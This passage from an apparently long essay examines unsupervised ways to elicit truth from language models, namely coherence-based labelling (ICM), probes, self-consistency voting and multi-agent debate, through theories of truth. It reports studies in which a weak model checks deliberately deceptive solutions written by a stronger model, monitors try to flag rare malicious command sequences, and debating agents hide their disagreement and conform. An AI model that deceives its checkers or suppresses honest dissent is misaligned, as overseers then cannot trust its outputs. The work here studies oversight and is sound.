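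The last row shows why predictability is not enough. When every example is labelled "True", a model assigns "True" a high probability whatever the next claim is. The uniform labels score higher than the correct ones even after the penalty, because with α at 50 a small gain in predictability outweighs several contradictions. In real searches, maximizing U also left many contradictions, so Wen and colleagues added a step that repairs them directly. Without any consistency rule, the search almost always gave every item the same label on a task that compares two responses, but rarely did so on questions about common misconceptions. The rule for maths forbids two Trues but not two Falses, so it does not by itself rule out labelling every solution False.

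### The search for a high score

A collection of *n* claims has 2ⁿ possible labellings, which is far too many to check, so ICM adds labels one at a time. It uses a method based on simulated annealing, a search technique that sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck.

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim, preferably one logically related to claims that already have labels, and give it the label that the model finds more probable. The search may also return to a claim it has already labelled, which allows it to correct mistakes.
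3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keep the pair with the highest U.
4. Keep the result if U has risen. If U has fallen by *d*, keep it with probability exp(−*d*/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and gradually drops.

With these settings, the search accepts a 5-point drop in score with probability 0.61 at the start and about 0.02 after a thousand steps. Because step 3 comes before step 4, a correct new label can overturn a wrong old one rather than be rejected for disagreeing with it. The search starts with a few random labels because starting with random labels for everything tended to trap it in a bad region, while starting with none gave the model too little information about the task. The finished labels then serve as fine-tuning data or as worked examples in a prompt.

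U is highest for the labels that the model finds most predictable among those that break few of the listed rules, and no part of U refers to the facts. ICM therefore assumes a coherence theory in the sense defined earlier, in the version that requires mutual support. A false set of labels can score highest if the model has learned its pattern more firmly than that of the true labels, and labels that match what most people would say are an obvious candidate.

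### Results with and without human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Meta's Llama 3.1 models, using four tasks. In GSM8K, the model judges whether a proposed solution to a school maths problem is right. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, the model chooses the more helpful and harmless of two responses. In the fourth task, the model sees two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and picks the man's. The table gives test accuracy with each source of labels.

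| Task | ICM | Benchmark's own labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | not tested |

On the first three tasks, the same models scored between 48% and 60% without any examples. The researchers write that the method's results looked too good to be true, so they reran it on files with the labels removed, and one of them replicated the findings on another model with separate code.

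Unlike the other rows, the Alpaca row measures agreement with people's preferences. Its training labels come from one crowdworker per item, and a test answer counts as correct if it matches the majority of four people. ICM therefore predicted a panel's preference better than individual crowdworkers' labels did, which is useful but does not involve truth. The gender task is closest to the situation Wen and colleagues designed the method for, because people are bad at it. Five annotators averaged 60% on the test posts, and a supervisor who relied on their labels would have held the model back.

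ICM's labels contain mistakes, but these hurt performance less than random mistakes do. Wen and colleagues added random errors to a set of correct labels until it was exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models prompted with ICM's labels did substantially better than models prompted with this set. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports the same pattern for predicting people's opinions. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of correctness. If so, a model learns easily from labels that express one idea, and it would presumably learn just as easily if that idea were wrong.

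They also tried the method on a commercial model, using the pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of responses. They trained a reward model, which scores responses, on these labels and used its scores to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. A second assistant learned from a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The production reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored the two assistants about equally on average, with the ICM assistant ahead on chat and safety and behind on maths and code. The ICM reward model was less accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels, but more accurate than one trained on 512.

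Wen and colleagues designed one task to be impossible for ICM. They made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and labeled that one the better poem. ICM did no better than chance. The intended labels were perfectly coherent, since anyone who knew the rule could predict each label from the others, but the model does not associate a poem's quality with mentioning the sun. ICM finds concepts that are already salient to the model under the given task description, so it will find truth only where truth is one of those concepts.

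### Simpler methods and failed replications

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, asked how much of this success depends on ICM's elaborate search. In their main alternative, bootstrapped prompting, the model first labels the claims without examples. Some of its answers then serve as examples in new prompts, and the model labels the claims again. In one version, the second round used eight examples per prompt and the third used 128. The method never computes mutual predictability, although repeated rounds may increase it indirectly.

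On the gender task, the model was as accurate after one round as it was with prompts containing ground-truth labels. On GSM8K, accuracy did not improve much until at least the second round. On Alpaca, examples with random labels worked about as well as examples with correct ones, so the examples probably just showed the model what kind of answer to give. ICM's success on Alpaca is therefore weak evidence that finding coherent labels helped.

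Enforcing consistency also worked almost as well as using ground-truth labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, though not on TruthfulQA. The researchers corrected the model's unaided answers so that contradictory claims could not both be true, then fine-tuned the model on the result. Its success fits poorly with Wen and colleagues' view that mutual predictability matters most. It is also surprising given how poorly CCS did in the table above. But Shrivastava and colleagues found that a probe modelled on mutual predictability did only about as well as CCS on a few datasets, where both often came close to a probe trained with labels.

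Their attempts to reproduce ICM with the published code failed. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had covered 256 items. On the gender task, it reached 65% and then fell to 60%. The original team confirmed that the settings were the same, and other researchers reported similar problems. Stopping at the peak would not be a fair remedy, because finding the peak requires correct labels. ICM is also slow. Each step has to recheck every label already in the set, so the work grows with the square of the number of claims. Labelling 256 items with the 70-billion-parameter Llama took hours, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

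The TruthfulQA result has a further weakness because the experiment's consistency rule uses information about which answers to a question share the same correct label. Suppose a question about Europe's largest non-capital city comes with several wrong answers. The rule forces them all to have the same label, so if one is absurd enough for the model to label it false, the rest are labeled correctly too, even if the model would have mislabeled them individually. Some of ICM's 90.9% may come from this leaked information about the correct labels.

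These experiments used at most about 2,500 training examples. With more than ten times as many, fine-tuning on ground-truth labels improved accuracy by about ten points on GSM8K and Alpaca. The simple methods gained less, usually nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that scale.

### The coherentist's reply to Russell

Coherence theorists answer Russell's story about the hanged bishop by saying that a true proposition must cohere with "some specified set of propositions", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, and not with just any consistent set that someone can invent. If the specified set is what people actually believe, the hanging conflicts with their beliefs about how the bishop died and with their general belief that newspapers report the trials of bishops.

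This reply has a counterpart in ICM but not in CCS. In ICM, the specified set is roughly what the training text led the model to expect. Whether two labels support each other depends on what the pretrained model has learned, so nobody can make the hanging more predictable by inventing a press conspiracy.

The reply works only as well as the set it specifies, and a pretrained model has learned more than one. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* applied ICM to the opinions of different countries and other personas. On a set of international survey questions, ICM's labels led to 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for labels taken from the real answers. The gains over a prompt without examples were large for Turkey and Jordan, not significant for Nigeria and Russia, and negative for Brazil. The same model can therefore produce several coherent sets of labels, depending on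 whose views the prompt specifies. This is useful for studying opinion, but on a factual question the prompt has to specify the truth rather than something else that people consistently say.

It can also be unclear whether a single correct set of labels exists. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applies ICM to moral judgments because people who follow different moral frameworks disagree about the right labels. A high score on these judgments shows agreement with the people who wrote the benchmark.

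A second difficulty is that the coherentist's set consists of beliefs, and a pretrained model may have none. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that a false belief is defective, whatever its other benefits. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake, but someone who falsely believes it does. The paper grants for the sake of argument that a pretrained model's internal states represent the world. But pretraining adjusts these states to predict text, so a state that represents the world falsely is not defective if it improves the predictions. The paper concludes that these states are not beliefs.

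They then argue that no norm requires a merely pretrained model to be coherent. People ought to have consistent beliefs because they are trying to represent a world that contains no contradictions. A pretrained model's function is to model text written by people who contradict one another, so a perfect model would reproduce their contradictions. It is arational, like a toaster, rather than irrational, like a person with contradictory beliefs. Fine-tuning for truthfulness can give the model's internal states a new function, and on their view such a model ought to be coherent. They concede that human ratings may connect a model only to what the raters think is true.

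On this argument, the kind of model ICM uses has no reason to be coherent. That doesn't make ICM illegitimate, because engineers can use coherence to sort through a model's expectations without supposing that the model is at fault when it is inconsistent, much as a historian looks for the consistent parts of an archive full of conflicting testimony. But it weakens the coherentist's reply to Russell, which relies on beliefs that somebody formed while trying to get things right. ICM relies on patterns in text, some of which come from people who were lying, joking or writing fiction.

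### Coherence as a short description

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a mathematical account of why choosing coherent answers might raise accuracy. They put the questions in some order and define the coherence of the answers *a*₁ to *a*ₙ as

log₂ P(*a*₁) + log₂ P(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + … + log₂ P(*a*ₙ | *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁)

where P comes from a chosen model, called the prior. If the model's probabilities were perfectly orderly, the order of the questions would make no difference and the sum would be the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers. Real models come close to this at best.

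ICM predicts each label from all the others, while this definition uses only the earlier ones. The difference matters for Russell's story. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to two claims, that Bishop Stubbs was hanged and that the newspapers hid his trial. It gives 0.99 to both being false, 0.01 to both being true, and zero to one being true without the other. The false story, in which both claims are labeled true, has a coherence of log₂ 0.01, or −6.6, compared with −0.01 for the true story. Both stories have a mutual predictability of zero, a perfect score, because either label makes the other certain. ICM's measure can therefore give a high score to a story whose claims predict each other but are improbable together. Qiu and colleagues expect the two measures to agree when a dataset has many loosely related questions, since each answer then has plenty of context under both measures.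 They also mention that philosophers disagree about whether mutual support is circular.

In information theory, the coherence of a set of answers is also minus the length of its shortest description under the prior, because an efficient code needs about −log₂ *p* bits to store something with probability *p*. The false story about the bishop takes about seven bits and the true one almost none. Statisticians often penalize long descriptions when fitting a hypothesis to labelled data, because a hypothesis that needs a long description may encode the individual examples instead of a general rule. This is called description-length regularization, and Qiu and colleagues show that favouring coherent answers amounts to the same thing.

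Their first theorem limits how misleading the labelled examples can be. Let *L* be the description length in bits, *N* the number of labelled questions and δ a small probability of failure. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|accuracy on all questions − accuracy on the labelled ones| ≤ √((2*L* + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2*N*)

With 1,000 labelled questions and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 11 percentage points if the answers take 10 bits to describe and 32 points if they take 100. The limit grows as *N* shrinks, and with no labels it does not constrain the gap.

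According to the main theorem, among all schemes that penalize description length, the one whose prior is closest to the process that generates the correct answers has the highest guaranteed accuracy. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best prior available in practice because it has learned from the largest sample.

They acknowledge that this guarantees little. The theorem is about maximizing a lower bound on accuracy, and a method with a better bound can still do worse on ordinary problems. They have not compared coherence with other kinds of regularization in an experiment. The result also holds only when log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the description length. For answers that take 100 bits, δ has to be far below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the guarantee concerns outcomes too rare to occur in practice.

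The step from the theorem to pretrained models seems to me the weakest part of the argument. The theorem requires a model to be close to the source of correct answers, but pretraining brings it close to what people write. What people write differs from the correct answers wherever writers share a mistake, which is where a supervisor most needs help.

Qiu and colleagues discuss the worry that coherence will lead to a conspiracy theory or some other consistent falsehood. They answer that the pretrained prior already makes most such falsehoods improbable, and that coherence only amplifies a tendency towards truth that the model must already have. Their condition is that the true answers, taken together, must be more coherent than a typical set drawn from the prior. They accept that the search can end in a coherent falsehood when this condition fails. But the condition looks too weak for a search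 that keeps the most coherent set, since a popular error might also be more coherent than a typical set. They also conjecture that coherence alone does as well as coherence combined with labelled examples, and give an informal argument for this.

Their most encouraging experiment used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters to check solutions to advanced maths problems by OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5. Some solutions were honest, and others came from prompts that asked for convincing errors. The small model rated the deceptive solutions as more probable when it judged them one at a time. When the researchers measured how much the solutions in each related group supported one another, the honest ones scored higher. A weak model may therefore be able to detect errors by comparing solutions, even if it misses them when checking each solution alone. However, nothing in the experiment encouraged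 GPT-5 to make its errors consistent with one another.

Other experiments show that accuracy can fall when the search goes too far. Qiu and colleagues had a one-billion-parameter Llama model answer 100 GSM8K questions and then revise its answers over 40 rounds, using some of its other answers as context. Averaged over 100 runs, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The best round in each run averaged 45.9% and came about halfway through. Some of that difference is luck, since chance inflates the best of 40 noisy scores, but picking the best round would again require labels. In early trials, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow, inaccurate pattern. The researchers reduced this by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original behaviour.

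In a demonstration that they call lightly cherry-picked, they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve science questions and four emotional ones and let it revise its answers for 2,048 rounds. The answers became more alike because the science answers took on the tone of the emotional ones. The answer about photosynthesis ended up describing it as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The experiment measured style rather than correctness, but it illustrates how coherence can increase for reasons unrelated to the facts.

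### Stress tests on less convenient data

The datasets in most of these studies suit the methods well. They contain about as many true claims as false ones, every claim has a definite answer, and no other feature of the claims is as prominent as truth. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time. They tested CCS, PCA probes and bootstrapped prompting, among other methods. They did not test ICM, so their results are only indirect evidence about it, through bootstrapped prompting, a similar method that needs less compute.

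The first test gave Llama 3.1 8B two solutions to a GSM8K problem, one right and one wrong, with a remark that a professor had endorsed one of the answers. The endorsed answer was chosen at random. According to the full paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points when one solution had extra exclamation marks and question marks, and less than two when its tense was changed. The loss seems to depend on how salient the feature is to the model. Cluster normalization, which had helped CCS with inserted opinions in earlier work, made no appreciable difference in this test.

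The second test used a distractor that was already in the data. Canavan and colleagues took political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labelled for accuracy and for political leaning, with no correlation between the two. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method found political leaning. Nearly every method still found political leaning even when the prompt clearly asked whether the statement was factually correct.

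I expect ICM to be vulnerable to the same problem. Labels that sort statements by party are easy to predict from one another and need not break any rule about contradictions. If ICM chose those labels, the specified set in the reply to Russell would be a party's outlook. The poem experiment gives some support to this, since ICM's labels followed whatever the model associated with good poetry instead of the intended concept.

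When every maths solution in the training set was wrong, CCS and PCA probes did at least as well as on balanced data, which surprised the researchers. In such a set, "True" is always the wrong ending and "False" is always right, so normalization should remove the difference between right and wrong along with the difference between the two words. The probes did get much worse when every solution was correct.

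A more realistic version required methods to detect malicious sequences of computer commands after training on sequences that were almost all safe, much like the data anyone looking for rare sabotage would have. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that relied on the unlabelled training set scored above 0.75.

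The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no factual answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would score the opinions near the middle of its scale. Instead, the methods were about as confident about politics as about arithmetic, and sometimes more so. Bootstrapped prompting classified all the politically liberal answers as correct, making the labels consistent with one another even though there were no factual answers to find. Some probes failed differently, by learning to tell maths from politics, partly because the mixture was artificial.

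Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to combine up to 256 probes in an ensemble, hoping that some would track truth even if the most salient feature was something else. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that tracked factual accuracy rather than political leaning on the PolitiFact statements. These ensembles failed on a similar test with online comments, where the prompt was about sexual explicitness but the probes tracked toxicity.

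The other remedy was to use labels from an easy task, judging which number is larger, to train a probe or to weight the probes in an ensemble. On the malicious commands, a probe trained only on these comparisons scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the best result under heavy imbalance, but 0.67 with the smaller model. The easy labels did not fix overconfidence about political opinions, even when combined with CCS or ensembles. Canavan and colleagues could tell which remedies had worked because they had the correct labels for the test data. A user who needed an unsupervised method would not have those labels, and so would not notice the failures.

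## Majority voting over sampled answers

In self-consistency voting, a program puts the same question to a language model many times and keeps the most frequent answer. The method therefore resembles a crude consensus theory, which holds that an answer is true because most speakers give it. Despite its name, it does not check whether statements are logically consistent with one another.

### How the vote works

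*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for problems that take several steps to solve. It used chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples lead the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers usually had the model write one solution, choosing the most probable word at each step. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 solutions at random, compared only their final answers and kept the most common one, even if it had less than half the votes.

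On the school maths problems of GSM8K, majority voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. On StrategyQA, whose questions need general knowledge and some inference, accuracy rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The much weaker UL2-20B improved only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K.

Majority voting relies on a guess by Wang and colleagues that correct solutions agree with one another more than incorrect ones do. Suppose the answer to a word problem is 18. One solution subtracts first and then multiplies, another works in the opposite order, and both reach 18. Faulty solutions that skip a step or misread a number end at 26, 14 and 9. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the whole solution. On GSM8K this scored 59.9%, compared with 74.4% for simple counting. Adjusting the probabilities for the length of the solution raised the score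 to 74.1%, but the adjusted probabilities were all similar, so the weighted vote was close to a simple count.

As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the answer the model would give most often over unlimited samples. If that answer is false, it still gets the highest score, and extra samples only make the vote more likely to return it. The method assumes a consensus theory, in the sense defined earlier, that requires only actual agreement. Other methods make the same assumption when they use the vote count as a training reward or a measure of confidence.

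### Condorcet's theorem and correlated votes

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that *n* voters, an odd number, choose between two answers. Each voter is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is then

P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

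where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. With 25 voters who are each right with probability 0.6, the majority is right about 85% of the time. If each is right with probability 0.4, the figure is about 15%.

Both effects grow quickly with the number of voters, *n*. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) shows that the probability of a wrong majority is at most exp(−2*n*(*p* − ½)²) when *p* is above one half, and that the same bound applies to the probability of a correct majority when *p* is below one half. With 1,000 voters, the probability of a wrong majority at *p* = 0.6, or of a correct one at *p* = 0.4, is at most about two in a billion.

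With more than two possible answers, the right answer only has to be more probable than each wrong answer, so its probability can be below one half (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025, *Debate or Vote*). If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and seven different wrong answers 10% of the time each, the right answer will win almost every large vote. But if the model is right 40% of the time and makes one particular mistake 45% of the time, that mistake will almost always win.

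The theorem also assumes that the votes are independent. If *r* is the average correlation between the errors of two voters, the effective number of votes is

*n*eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance. Averaging *n* independent votes divides the variance of one vote by *n*, but a correlation of *r* between each pair of votes makes the variance of the average 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times larger. The effective number is therefore *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). At *r* = 0.1, 1,000 votes are equivalent to 1,000/100.9, or about 9.9, independent votes. Adding more votes cannot raise the effective number above 1/*r*, which is 10 in this case.

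Samples from one model are independent for any one question, because the program draws each of them separately. The correlation appears across questions, because the model is more accurate on some questions than on others. The following invented cases all have two possible answers and a model that is right 60% of the time on average.

| Probability of a right answer | Correlation between samples | 25 votes are worth | Accuracy of the vote |
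|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every question | 0 | 25 | 85% |
| 0.7 on half the questions, 0.5 on the rest | 0.04 | 12.5 | 74% |
| 0.9 on half the questions, 0.3 on the rest | 0.38 | 2.5 | 51% |

In the last row, voting does worse than a single sample. It raises accuracy on the easy half from 90% to almost 100%, but lowers it on the hard half from 30% to under 2%. The effective number of votes measures only how much random variation averaging removes, so it does not predict this loss.

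### Whose agreement a vote records

In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein mentions somebody who buys several copies of the same morning newspaper to make sure that its report is true. Samples from one model are a little like those copies, since they all come from the same parameters and training text. But the samples differ from one another, so it may be fairer to compare voting to asking one witness the same question forty times. Repetition will correct an occasional slip of the tongue, but a witness who misremembers the colour of the car will give the same wrong colour almost every time.

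Consensus theorists such as Habermas require more than a majority vote. Forty samples from one model trivially meet his requirement that speakers have an equal voice, but they exclude every other speaker. Each sample is also generated without access to the others, so a sound argument in one cannot correct a mistake in the other 39. The vote counts only the final answers and ignores the reasoning behind them.

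Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, tried to use some of the information that vote counting discards. Their system aligns the solutions, finds the step where they diverge, and has a model compare the reasoning on each side of the split. They separately tested problems where the majority was wrong but at least one solution was right, on which voting scores zero by definition. The system chose the right answer on 65% of these problems in GSM8K and 82% in a set of competition problems. However, they trained the model that compares the reasoning on problems with known answers, so the full method is not unsupervised.

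In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) defend the consensus theory of truth for language models. They argue that a text-only model has contact with the world only through its training text, people's ratings of its answers, and its conversations, all of which people can alter. If someone replaced "Apples are red" with "Apples are rainbow-colored" throughout the training text, the model would probably say that apples are rainbow-coloured. Arai and Tsugawa conclude that nothing guarantees that the model's statements match the world, so correspondence is the wrong theory of truth for those statements.

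They replace it with an account taken from the philosopher Robert Brandom, in which whether a claim is correct depends on the norms by which speakers hold one another responsible. In their view, human ratings bring a language model into such a practice. A low rating works like a sanction, and the practice that people and models share determines which statements are correct.

The argument that correspondence is the wrong theory because people can alter the sources looks weak. A forger can alter a parish register, but its entries are still true or false depending on who was born and when. The account also has trouble with a group of raters who all reward the same falsehood. Brandom himself insists on the difference between what a community does and what it ought to do. Arai and Tsugawa try to keep that difference by separating the view from inside a practice, where members follow norms, from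 the view from outside, where an observer sees only dispositions. This may explain how norms can exist in a physical world, but it gives an engineer no way to tell that the raters are mistaken.

Even if their argument succeeds, it does not support self-consistency voting. Their argument is about agreement between a model and the people who talk to it and rate it. They extend it to models that rate one another, but that is closer to a panel of different models than to one model sampled forty times.

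### Mistakes that one model repeats

On hard questions, a vote can lower accuracy more often than it raises it. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on the 198 graduate-level science questions of the GPQA Diamond benchmark. A 64-sample vote had lower expected accuracy than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The pattern also held on the 151 questions he looked at only after fixing his predictions.

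Average accuracy nevertheless rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few large gains outweighed many smaller losses. When a model gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time and some wrong answer more often, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most 20 points. When the right answer is only slightly more common than any wrong answer, voting can raise accuracy by far more, and the largest gains were 66 and 70 points. Each question has four options, so Llama was barely better than guessing before voting.

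One remedy is to vote only on questions where voting helps. Bahuguna calculated that choosing the best number of samples for each question would raise Qwen's accuracy to 48.6%, but part of that gain is luck, and choosing this way requires knowing the correct answers. A rule that needs no labels accepted an answer if at least 75% of the first eight samples agreed on it, and otherwise held a full vote. It scored 36.8%, practically the same as always voting.

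Both models answer without the long reasoning that many newer models do first. Such reasoning corrects slips, so it might make voting work better. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off without changing its parameters. He drew eight samples per problem on five benchmarks and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. If five of the eight samples are wrong, and four of those give 12 while one gives 15, then 6 of the 10 pairs of wrong answers match, so the score is 0.6.

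| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition maths) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on. A model makes fewer mistakes when it reasons, so the problems it still gets wrong might be ones with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. Wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning on in all nine cases with enough problems to compare.

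This did not make voting less useful overall. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average, so repeated errors could decide the vote on fewer problems. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy, both for models that reasoned and for those that did not.

Althoubi also tested whether giving confident samples more weight would help. He combined seven weighting methods with eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting after correcting for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, five passed the usual significance threshold, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. Weighting made no difference to the outcome in 98.5% of cases. For some confidence signals, the link to correctness even reversed.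 In the 8B model, a high probability for the final answer was associated with a right answer when reasoning was off and a wrong one when it was on.

Samples can also agree for reasons unrelated to the question's content. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people had drawn for a graduate course. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 often gave the same answer to a GPQA Diamond question in at least 80% of its samples, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Ding shuffled the options and found that some of the agreement came from a preference for an option's position in the list.

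### Errors that different models share

Polling different models answers Wittgenstein's complaint more directly, since the votes no longer come from a single source. But the models can still pick up the same mistakes, because developers train them on overlapping text and with similar methods.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes about as informative as 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel scored 72.0% and the best single model 71.8%, while Kohli estimated that independent voters of the same quality would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the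 best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A vote among 100 people determined the correct answers, so some of the shared errors may be cases where the models and the crowd read a sentence differently.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten models used as judges, which makes their ten votes equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, including those from different companies.

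*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence of how such errors affect a vote. The study put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905.

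Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability has to come from better models or access to legal sources, not from consensus. That is probably right for a law firm that can test the models first, but someone without labels does not know which of the 15 is best. The models' average accuracy was about 0.75, so the vote was roughly ten points better than a model picked at random, and it beat all but four of them.

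They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group as a whole knows the answers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with four options per question, 15 random guesses would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues found that it lowered the correlation between the errors of two models' probes from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the rate at which both probes accepted the same false claim only fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. If two judges each accept a false claim with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation *r*, both accept it with probability

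*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10%, lowering *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces this from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving *p* to 5% while leaving *r* at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%. Making the judges more accurate can therefore help more than making them more varied.

### Discussion before the vote

Habermas's ideal suggests another remedy, which is to have models discuss their answers before voting. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model or several different models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. A majority vote then usually decides the final answer, without a judge.

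Choi and colleagues compared this with voting on the first answers. They used five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks and tried nine forms of discussion. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Single answer | Vote without discussion | Best form of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model of how agents revise their answers. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer, and in each round it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent it sees giving that answer. Suppose every agent starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so it gives the right answer with probability 0.6. If it reads five answers, on average three will be right and two wrong, so its expected weights become 6 and 4 and the probability is still 0.6. They prove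 that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value stays the same however long the discussion goes on.

The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore the arguments for them, so it leaves out the feature of discussion that might favour the truth. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) include this feature in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the majority hides its view with probability *c*, and if it does, it comes to believe the majority's answer with probability *a*. If it speaks up, the disagreement makes agents reconsider, and they move towards the right answer at a net rate γ.

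Suppose that nearly everyone is wrong and a few agents are right. In each round the correct minority loses a share *ca* of its members through conformity and gains a share (1 − *c*)γ through open disagreement. It grows only if the gain is larger than the loss, which means that *c* must be below

*c*\* = γ / (γ + *a*)

With γ = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, a correct minority can win only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

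To measure these rates in language models, Mansuri and colleagues asked each agent for its answer twice per round, once in front of the others and once in private. Their main task gave each agent different clues, so the group had to pool them to find the answer. Across nine models, the further the rate of hidden disagreement rose above *c*\*, the less discussion helped. Instructions to value cohesion increased hidden disagreement. Reasoning models hid their disagreement less but stayed above their threshold, because they also adopted the majority's view more readily in private. Turning reasoning off made discussion more useful. The rate of hidden disagreement thus offers a way to measure whether participants meet Habermas's requirement to give their honest opinion, but honesty is not enough if they also give way too easily.

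When discussion leads agents to a wrong answer, it also removes the disagreement that could have signaled the error. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) followed 1,963 questions on which agents disagreed at first, and by the third round the agents had unanimously chosen a wrong answer to 23.9% of them. A plain vote would presumably have got some of these wrong too, but it would have left a record of the disagreement. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) describes a similar loss in medical question answering, where disagreement among models can indicate that a person should take over the case.

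### Problems on which wrong answers scatter

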